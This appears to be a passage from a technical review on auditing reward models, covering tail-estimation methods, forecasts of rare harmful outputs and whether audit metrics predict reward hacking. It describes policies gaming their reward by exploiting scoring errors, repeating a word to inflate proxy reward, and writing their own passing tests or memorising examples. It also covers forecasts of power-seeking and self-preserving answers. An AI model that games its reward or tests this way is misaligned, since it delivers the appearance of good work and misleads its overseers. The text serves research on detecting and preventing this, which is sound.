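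All these figures assume independent tests. A thousand responses to ten prompts aren't independent if the reward model fails on some prompts and works on others. In the extreme case, the auditor has effectively tested only ten prompts, and the 95% upper limit on the share of bad prompts is 26%.

### Log-survival plots

Counting failures ignores how close the other responses came to failing. Tail estimation tries to use this information by predicting very large values from the moderately large ones in the sample.

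The simplest tool is a log-survival plot, which shows the share of values above each level on a logarithmic scale. An exponential tail appears as a straight line, a lighter tail bends downward, and a heavier tail flattens out. For a standard normal distribution, the share falls by factors of 7, 17 and 43 as the level rises from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. For an exponential distribution with scale 1, it falls by a factor of 2.7 at each step. For a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x², the factors are 4, 2.3 and 1.8.

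Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the scores of incorrect responses in this way before choosing n. If answers are either right or wrong and errors are independent of correctness, the slope at the far right shows whether best-of-n accuracy will approach 100%, level off or return to its starting value as n grows.

The plot is also least reliable at the far right. A point with k responses above it has a relative error of about 1/√k, which is 32% for ten responses and 100% for one. The plot also requires graded responses, because the auditor has to know which ones are incorrect.

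### Peaks over a threshold

A more formal method fits a curve to the largest values only. The auditor picks a high threshold t, keeps the values above it and subtracts t from each. For any distribution whose maximum follows one of the three limit laws of extreme value theory, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as t rises:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ distinguishes the three laws. If ξ is positive, the tail falls like a power of y. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. As ξ goes to zero, the formula approaches e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

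The fitted curve can then estimate probabilities beyond the data. If k of N values exceed t, the estimated share above t + y is k/N times the probability in the formula. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores exceed 3 and the fitted σ is 1. The score that one response in a million exceeds depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Score that one response in 1,000,000 exceeds |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 13.8 |
| 0.2 | 41.5 |

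With 50 excesses and a true shape of zero, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.14, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell these three cases apart. A lower threshold would provide more data, but it would also include ordinary scores that the formula doesn't describe.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail, in which P(X > x) falls like x^(−1/ξ), and estimates ξ from the k largest values. With the values in descending order, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, the formula is

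ξ = (1/k) · [log(x₁/x_(k+1)) + log(x₂/x_(k+1)) + … + log(x_k/x_(k+1))]

The Hill estimator of ξ averages the logarithm of the ratio between each value above the cutoff and the cutoff. It works because, for a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean ξ.

Suppose the six largest values in a sample are 20, 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4. With k = 5, the cutoff is 4. The logarithms of the ratios of the five larger values to the cutoff are 1.61, 1.10, 0.81, 0.56 and 0.22, and their average, 0.86, is the estimate of ξ. With k = 3, the cutoff is 7 and the estimate is 0.61. If the sample has 1,000 values, the first estimate implies that about one value in 8,400 exceeds 100, and the second implies about one in 25,000. Neither estimate is precise, since the standard error is roughly ξ/√k, or 0.38 for the first and 0.35 for the second.

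The estimator also can't identify a light tail from a finite sample, because it averages logarithms that are never negative. For a standard normal sample, where the correct shape is zero, it gives about 0.21 when applied to the top 5% and 0.11 when applied to the top 0.5%. Analysts therefore usually plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays constant.

Reward models add a further difficulty because their scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to each of the six values above changes no preference, but it lowers the estimate for k = 5 from 0.86 to 0.36. In theory, the effect of such a shift disappears far enough into a power-law tail, but six values from an ordinary audit don't reach that far. The peaks-over-threshold method avoids this problem because it uses only differences from the threshold.

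### Measured tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, which had both done reasonably well on RewardBench. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated from five random starting tokens.

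They compared the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions, and plotted the Hill estimate for different cutoffs. The OpenAssistant model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's scores for the text by Llama were also approximately normal, and the Hill estimate never settled on a constant value, so it gave no sign of a heavy tail.

Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier suggested it might be heavier than exponential. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. If accurate, an estimate of 0.20 means a power-law tail that falls like 1/x⁵, but a normal sample can produce a similar estimate. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the results for text generated by Llama, because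 a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

This is reasonable evidence that the bulk of these scores has no heavy tail, but it is weak evidence about rare responses. If one response in 100,000 had a heavy-tailed error, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none of them. The measurements are also of scores rather than errors. Best-of-n selection with OASST, an OpenAssistant reward model also built on Pythia 1.4B, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, so a roughly normal distribution of scores on random text doesn't protect against harmful errors.

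Because random sampling reaches so little of the tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring text, but found only modest scores. Such a search can uncover errors that no feasible sample would contain, but it can't show how often a policy would produce them, so its results can't be used to estimate the tail.

### Best-of-Tails and a different meaning of "heavy"

Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator to decide how strongly to favor high scores on each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, first divides the scores by a maximum so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then applies the estimator to the gaps between the top scores and 1:

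κ = average of log((1 − S_(k+1)) / (1 − S_i)) over the k highest scores

where k is about √n. They call a tail heavy if κ is large, which means that many responses score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of responses within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10% of responses are within 0.01 of it, and with κ = 0.5, only 0.01% are.

Neither of these tails is heavy in the usual sense, because no score can exceed 1. A "heavy" tail in Best-of-Tails therefore doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured.

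Best-of-Tails uses κ to choose a setting between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at the halfway setting, and 1.8 times under the linear rule. A large κ moves the method toward the more cautious linear rule, because when many candidates already score near the maximum, favoring the very highest gains little and increases the exposure to errors.

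Hsu and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, and general instructions. They used up to 1,024 candidates and four reward models, and on the tasks with checkable answers they also used three language models. In the cases they highlight, true reward peaked and then declined under soft and ordinary best-of-n, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. Across all combinations, it sometimes beat every alternative and sometimes only matched the best of them. These results support adapting the selection rule to the prompt, but they don't show that κ identifies the prompts where the reward model is wrong.

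The tail estimate may not show where the reward model is unreliable. It uses no grades, so an easy prompt with many correct, high-scoring answers can get the same estimate as a prompt where an error causes many high scores. Gui and colleagues found that a similar statistic, the spread of the top scores, predicted harm poorly. Best-of-Tails also sets its midpoint at the median κ over all prompts, so half the prompts always get a setting on the exponential side of the midpoint, even if the reward model is unreliable on every prompt.

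The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of maximum score. If the four highest scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, then κ from the top three is 1.39. Dividing by a maximum twice as large halves every score and reduces κ to 0.05. Comparing each prompt with the median partly corrects for this. Many published score sets don't come with a known maximum, which is partly why Gui and colleagues couldn't run a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails on their public data.

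Estimates of κ are noisier with small samples. The relative standard error is about 1/√k, which is 18% with 1,024 candidates and 38% with 50, where k is only 7. Hsu and colleagues warn that variance is high below 50 candidates and that scores with several separate clusters can distort the estimate. Such clusters are likely if correct and incorrect answers form two groups.

### Forecasting rare behaviors from the ten highest scores

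Few studies check a tail forecast against a much larger sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for harmful behavior by language models. The goal was to predict, from a few hundred test queries that seem safe, whether any of tens of thousands of later queries would produce a harmful response.

A query that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful response once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this probability, p, the query's elicitation probability. It gives every query a measurable degree of risk, even if none of its sampled responses is harmful. They convert it to a score

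ψ = −log(−log p)

which spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. If the largest values of ψ follow the Gumbel law, the upper end of their log-survival plot is approximately a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. Suppose p is 10^−6 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10^−4 for the riskiest of 1,000. −log p has fallen by a third, so the forecast for p is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, with 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, with 100,000.

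The main experiments used queries designed to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all observed scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Fit to ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
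|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The fit to the top scores underestimated the riskiest query's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

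This comparison is direct evidence against using whole-distribution statistics to predict extremes. The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on ordinary queries, and a curve that fits ordinary queries well can be badly wrong about the riskiest ones. The two methods also assume different tail shapes, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap between them.

The tail fit needed a reasonably large sample to clearly outperform the log-normal fit. With 100 test queries, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the data, which is too large a share to represent the tail well. At that size, the tail fit's average error for the riskiest query was 2.0 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. With 1,000 queries, the tail fit's error fell to 1.3, while the log-normal fit's error barely changed. An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 20, so the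 forecasts are better suited to warning that a problem is likely than to setting a precise limit.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a language model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of such an answer was 0.05 for the tail fit and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the bad answer more likely than not, and on those questions the two errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

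Jones and colleagues name Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) as the most closely related earlier work. Wu and Hilton forecast how often a model's top choice would be one specific token, given prompts from a synthetic distribution. Jones and colleagues extended the approach to longer responses and a wider range of behaviors.

### From rare behaviors to reward model errors

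The same method could in principle forecast failures of best-of-n. An auditor would replace a query's elicitation probability with the probability that best-of-n returns a bad response to a given prompt. The auditor can compute this probability from a graded pool of responses, for any n up to the size of the pool. The auditor would do this for 1,000 prompts, fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and forecast the highest among 100,000 prompts.

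The main obstacle is the number of responses that must be graded. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the language model, without sampling. When they estimated probabilities by sampling, they drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and checked every output for a keyword. An auditor of mathematics or code could use an answer checker instead of the keyword search. For counseling or fiction, a person or a judge model would have to grade at least a million responses.

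The highest-scoring responses have the fewest grades. To estimate the share of correct answers in the top 0.1% with a standard error of five percentage points, an auditor needs up to 100 graded responses from that slice, which means generating and scoring up to 100,000. This is feasible because scoring usually takes little compute. For the top 0.001%, the same precision requires up to 10 million scored responses.

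A judge model's errors also matter more in the tail. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good responses and the true failure rate is 0.1%, about ten in eleven of the failures it reports are false alarms. Missed failures are worse, because the judge may share the reward model's preferences. If both favor confident language, for example, the judge will tend to pass responses whose scores that preference has inflated, and an audit of the highest-scoring responses will contain a higher proportion of them.

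The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Best-of-n meets this condition as long as the prompts and the reference policy stay the same. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because training soon changes the policy that produced the audited responses.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how far training can move a policy. They trained a small language model with PPO on a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the responses repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The run had a KL penalty that adjusted itself toward a fixed target, but it did not cap the reward. A cap could have prevented this result. A tail fitted to the starting policy's use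 of "the" would have had little bearing on how often the trained policy repeats it.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts for deployed models with current data so that the forecasts are less vulnerable to changes in the queries. An auditor could also update forecasts during training, but each one would soon be out of date.

### No sample rules out a failure rarer than it can contain

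Even if the distribution never changes, a forecast beyond the data depends on the tail keeping its shape, which the data can't confirm. The limit that Gui and colleagues proved for curves of true reward from a finite pool also applies to every other audit statistic. An example is the comparison between a safe reward model with independent, normally distributed errors and a copy in which heavy-tailed errors replace the normal ones on one random response in a million.

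If both reward models score the same 16,000 responses, there is a 98.4% probability that the sample contains no response with a replaced error. In that case the two sets of scores are identical, and so is any statistic computed from them, including preference accuracy, tail excess, a Hill estimate and a generalized Pareto fit. An audit that passes the safe reward model 95% of the time must therefore pass the copy at least 93% of the time, even though the copy loses the whole benefit of selection at a large enough n.

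A larger sample can still miss rarer defects. Three million responses would include at least one replaced error 95% of the time, but would probably miss a defect that occurs in one response out of 100 million. No estimator avoids this, because the information about the missed defect isn't in the sample.

Developers can test whether the tail is stable over a limited range by fitting a small sample and checking the forecast against a larger one. Jones and colleagues did this for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but generating that many to check would be too expensive. A successful forecast at one scale makes a stable tail more plausible at the next, but a rare kind of error may still first appear there.

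Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve of true reward beyond the size of the graded pool. A forecast of failure is safer to act on. If it is wrong, the developer loses some performance by lowering n, or some time by repairing the reward model. A developer who relies on a mistaken forecast of safety could choose an n at which best-of-n does worse than random choice.

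## Whether audit metrics predict reward hacking

A defect can be too rare to affect an average and still ruin best-of-n, but that possibility doesn't tell a developer how often real reward models have such defects. Several groups of researchers have looked for an answer by auditing reward models, optimizing against them and comparing the results. Their experiments measure three different outcomes:

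- final policy quality, which is the true reward of the policy after training
- the best-of-n gain, which is how much better the selected response is than a random one
- the fall after a peak, which is how far true reward drops if optimization continues for too long

Experimenters can report a policy's best score, its final score, or the fall between them. Only the fall is direct evidence of overoptimization, and a metric that predicts one of these outcomes may not predict the others. In a training run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy learned to answer medical questions from a reward based on checklists. Its score on questions from outside the training data peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising, to 72%. Reporting only the best checkpoint would hide this decline. An experimenter who saw only the last checkpoint's score couldn't tell whether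 the policy had become worse or had never been better.

### Accuracy and policy performance

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

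One study measured the share of the possible gain in true reward that each proxy reward model delivered. For example, if optimizing the true reward directly raises it from 2 to 6, and optimizing the proxy with the same settings raises it from 2 to 5, the proxy delivers 75% of the gain. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could deliver quite different shares.

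The experiment may overstate how well accuracy predicts reward hacking. Random label flips mostly add noise, whereas a systematic preference in real data, such as one for long answers, gives a policy something to exploit. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent pairs would.

The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n on pairs comparing a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO on pairs comparing one of the best responses with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward responses with higher true reward. An auditor who expects heavy optimization should therefore test whether the reward model can tell the best responses from middling ones.

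Other changes to the test set had smaller or less consistent effects. Drawing all the responses from the policy that was later optimized lowered the correlation for best-of-n to 0.64 and raised it for PPO to 0.65. Grading five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted preference probabilities are from observed frequencies, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

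To study the fall after a peak, Wen and colleagues first considered regressional Goodhart with normal errors, where true reward rises with the score at a constant slope. They calculated the relationship between accuracy A and this slope numerically, but it simplifies to

slope = cos²(π(1 − A))

The slope is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%, so in this benign case an auditor could infer from accuracy how much selection helps.

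Some best-of-n results were clear exceptions to this curve. True reward hardly fell under any proxy when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them when that model was replaced by one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Some pairs from the two groups had similar accuracy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that equal validation loss means equal robustness, and these results count against that idea.

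### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Researchers have also tested whether public benchmarks predict the results of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the PPE benchmark to find out which low-compute measurements predict those results. PPE has 16,038 human votes between responses from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can check for correctness. The researchers trained a language model separately with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between anonymous responses.

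The outcome measure was the quality of the final policy, as judged by users. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Chance can easily distort a correlation within such a narrow group, but developers usually choose their reward models from this group.

PPE's accuracy scores also show how an average over tasks can hide a failure. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 61% of the time on average over five tasks, but only 49% of the time on the programming problems of MBPP+. For InternLM2-7B-Reward, the figures were 60% and 44%. These failures are not rare, and an auditor can find them by reading the results for each task. The 2025 review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the performance of trained policies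 better than average scores do.

For best-of-n, PPE reports both the highest accuracy at any n up to 32 and the accuracy at n = 32. The difference between the two is how far accuracy has fallen from its peak by n = 32. Frick and colleagues note that the highest accuracy is fairly insensitive to overoptimization, so a leaderboard based on it alone would not show the decline that many reward models had on MBPP+.

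Malik and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO more directly when they validated RewardBench 2. They used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks. The average scores of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO and averaged its scores on nine sets of tasks, where its average before training was 54.1.

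| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, low scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also had the highest best-of-16 result, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Across all 17, benchmark score has a rank correlation of about 0.79 with best-of-16 results and −0.04 with PPO results. Among the nine decent reward models built on Tulu, the correlation with PPO results is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

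So the benchmark could identify very poor reward models, but among decent ones its score no longer predicted how well PPO would work. PPO's results depended more on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models and whether the reward model had trained on similar prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than use the published reward model directly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the correlation between existing benchmarks and later results as weak.

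The PPO results don't show which reward models led to reward hacking. Malik and colleagues tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate checkpoint. If a policy's score had risen to 60 and then fallen to 40, they would have reported 60. The low results for reward models built on Llama could mean that policies exploited errors early or that training made little progress.

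### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still produce a poor policy within a fixed amount of training. Suppose a policy gives a good response with probability p and a bad one otherwise. If training adjusts the log-odds of the good response, the expected score rises at a rate of

p(1 − p) · (S(good) − S(bad))

With p = 0.5, the rate is 0.25 when the gap is one point and 0.0025 when it is 0.01 points. Training therefore begins a hundred times more slowly with the smaller gap, even though the reward model ranks the two responses correctly in both cases.

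*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect through reward variance, which is how much the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt vary. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the problem in the example above, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low on that scale if the responses with very different scores are ones that the policy almost never writes.

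The time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the score.

They also prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all others, so training quickly shifts the policy toward that response even though the rest of the ranking is wrong. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

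In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and from other language models. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed its scores so that the policy's responses all scored about the same. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of the six.

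After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had these correlations with properties of the reward models:

| Property | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The experiment used only six reward models, and the researchers designed the perfectly accurate one to make policies learn slowly. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful. They do show that early in training, how fast a policy learns from a reward model can matter more than the model's accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies even raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, true reward leveled off sooner with the proxies and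 sometimes fell.

Final policy quality therefore depends on both how fast true reward rises and whether it later falls, which an auditor needs to separate. If an accurate reward model produces a weak policy, the policy may have exploited the model's errors or barely changed. So the correlation between accuracy and final quality, whether high or low, isn't enough to show whether accuracy predicts reward hacking. This is another reason for caution about the correlation of −0.881 between Reward Auditor's risk measure and win rates after training.

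Razin and colleagues expect accurate reward models to be less vulnerable to reward hacking in general. In their experiments, the reward models that tended to cause reward hacking were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. Best-of-n sampling avoids slow learning because it uses only how the reward model ranks responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

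### A direct test with best-of-n

Gui and colleagues tested whether tail excess predicts harm better than ordinary accuracy does. They used PPE's correctness data, which has 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task. With 13 trained reward models, this made 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. For each pair, their audit has five steps:

1. Split the prompts into two halves with the same mix of language models.
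2. On one half, calculate tail excess, which is the share of correct responses among the top four scores minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts.
3. If tail excess is negative, calculate the accuracy of best-of-n on that half for eight values of n from 1 to 32, and cap n at the best one. If it isn't, keep n at 32.
4. On the other half, compare accuracy at the chosen n with accuracy at n = 32.
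5. Swap the two halves and repeat.

If ten of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct but only one of the top four is, that prompt contributes 25% − 31%, or about −6 percentage points. Some value of n will nearly always look better than 32 by chance, so the split separates the prompts used to choose a cap from those used to test it. If the cap still helps on the test prompts, it probably reflects a real decline.

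Tail excess was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all on MBPP+. For each reward model, the table gives the share of program pairs ranked correctly, the tail excess in percentage points, the n with the highest accuracy, and the fall in accuracy from that n to n = 32.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Fall by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
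| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B had a statistically significant rise and fall in accuracy. Accuracy never rose for the four reward models with a best n of 1.

The wrong programs at the top of these rankings looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

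Capping n raised accuracy on the six pairs by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Over all 65 pairs the average gain was 0.85 points, almost all of it from those six. Soft best-of-n, which favors high scores less strictly, also gained 9.2 points on the six pairs after similar tuning. The benefit therefore came from weakening selection where the reward model was bad, rather than from the cap specifically.

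### Accuracy predicted harm as well as tail excess did

Each of the 65 pairs was tested once for each half of the prompts, giving 130 tests. In nine of them, the cap produced a statistically significant gain on the other half of the prompts. Gui and colleagues compared how well three statistics identified these nine tests. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a statistic ranks a randomly chosen test from the nine as riskier than a randomly chosen test from the other 121. They also reported average precision, which is high when most of the tests ranked riskiest are among the nine. Random ordering would give an AUC of 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.07.

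| Statistic | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 | 0.825 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 | 0.057 |

The AUCs for tail excess and rank accuracy are statistically indistinguishable here. Nine positive and 121 negative cases make 1,089 positive-negative pairs, and the two AUCs differ by about a dozen of them. Gui and colleagues accept that their results rule out any claim that average ranking quality can't predict reward hacking in practice.

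The table of failures shows why accuracy did so well. Four of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs correctly less than half the time, and the other two were barely above half. Errors were spread throughout the ranking, so almost any measure of quality would have revealed them. None of the 65 pairs combined good accuracy with a bad tail, which is the case where the two statistics would disagree.

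This is the best available evidence that developers can rely on accuracy for best-of-n at small n. Measuring accuracy takes fewer grades than measuring the tail, and in this test accuracy would have identified nearly every pair that needed a cap. However, developers have to measure it on the task in question and on responses like the ones they will select from. The same reward models looked acceptable when PPE averaged over all five tasks.

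The test is too small to show that hidden tail failures are rare. Even if the 65 pairs were independent, finding no such failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.5%. The pairs share 13 reward models and five sets of prompts, so they aren't independent and the true limit is higher. The nine positive cases aren't independent either, since eight come from MBPP+ and both halves of a single pair can count. PPE dates from 2024, so its language models and reward models are not current.

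The "tail" in this test is also wide. The top four of 32 responses are the top eighth of the ranking, which matters most for best-of-n when n is around 8. A defect that made every response in the top 0.1% worthless could lower this tail excess by at most 0.8 percentage points and best-of-32 accuracy by about 3 points, but it could lower best-of-1,000 accuracy by 63 points. Gui and colleagues repeated the analysis with the top two and the top eight responses and got AUCs of 0.972 and 0.976, but a pool of 32 can't isolate anything narrower than the top 3%.

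The experiments did not include policy training. Their results suggest that an audit of the starting policy might not remain valid during training, because all six negative values of tail excess changed sign depending on which language model had written the programs. For Eurus-7B, tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The fall by n = 32 was 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 points for Claude. Switching between language models is not the same as training a policy, but training also changes the responses, and the reward model's errors may change with them.

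### A failure caused partly by formatting

Gui and colleagues also tested larger pools, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, accuracy never fell significantly after its peak in any of the eight combinations of reward model and benchmark, up to n = 256.

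Without the question, one combination failed, MATH-500 with the Tulu 3 8B reward model. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256. Tail excess in the top 1% was +5.4 points with the question and −3.1 points without it.

It would be natural to conclude that a reward model needs to see the question, but removing it had also changed the format. A chat model's input labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. The normal input had the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's, whereas the answer-only input presented the answer as a message from the user. Gui and colleagues therefore ran two controls that kept the normal roles:

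| Input to the Tulu reward model | Rank accuracy | Top 1% tail excess | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 0.5, not significant |
| Answer only, as the user's message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 6.0, significant |
| Question replaced by a note that it was omitted | 69.8% | +4.9 | 0.8, not significant |
| Question from a different problem | 61.3% | +2.3 | 1.0, not significant |

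The reward model still worked fairly well when the question was missing but the roles were right, so the missing question alone can't explain the failure. The change of role is probably part of the cause. A developer could make the same formatting mistake in a real system, so an audit should use exactly the deployed system's input format.

Rank accuracy dropped by 16 points, so it also gave some warning of this failure. But it didn't distinguish the harmful case from a harmless one. On GSM8K, the same reward model with answer-only input had an even lower rank accuracy, 56.9%, but no significant fall.

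### Forecasting when hacking begins

None of these tests predicts when during training a policy will start to exploit its reward. *SimHack* makes this prediction for programming tasks with known loopholes, where the reward comes from automatic tests rather than a learned reward model. In one set of tasks, the policy can write its own test function and make it pass, and in the other it can memorize the examples in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses use the loophole.

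In these experiments, how often a policy hacked before training did not reliably predict the onset of reward hacking, although earlier work had found this rate informative. Some policies with a higher initial rate took longer to reach the onset. Policies with the same initial rate reached it at very different times if the learning rate, the order of problems or the number of responses per problem differed, and even exact repeats of a training run varied considerably. An audit of the starting policy can't capture these differences, because they arise from training.

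Sampling more responses per problem tends to make reward hacking start earlier, because training can reinforce a hack only after one has appeared. If 0.1% of responses hack at the start, a training step with 16 problems and 16 responses to each has a 23% chance of containing at least one hack. With 64 responses to each problem, the chance is 64%.

SimHack simulates this process without training the model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real training runs. Hacking on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

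The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. They then forecast the onset for eight training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model by simulating each setup 100 times. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. The estimate from real runs was less accurate because the onset varies so much between repeats that the median of five is noisy. Across the eight setups, predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85.

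Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight setups, probably because hacking never took over before the runs ended. Excluding that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The method saves computing time only if a developer wants to compare several setups, because the ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49.

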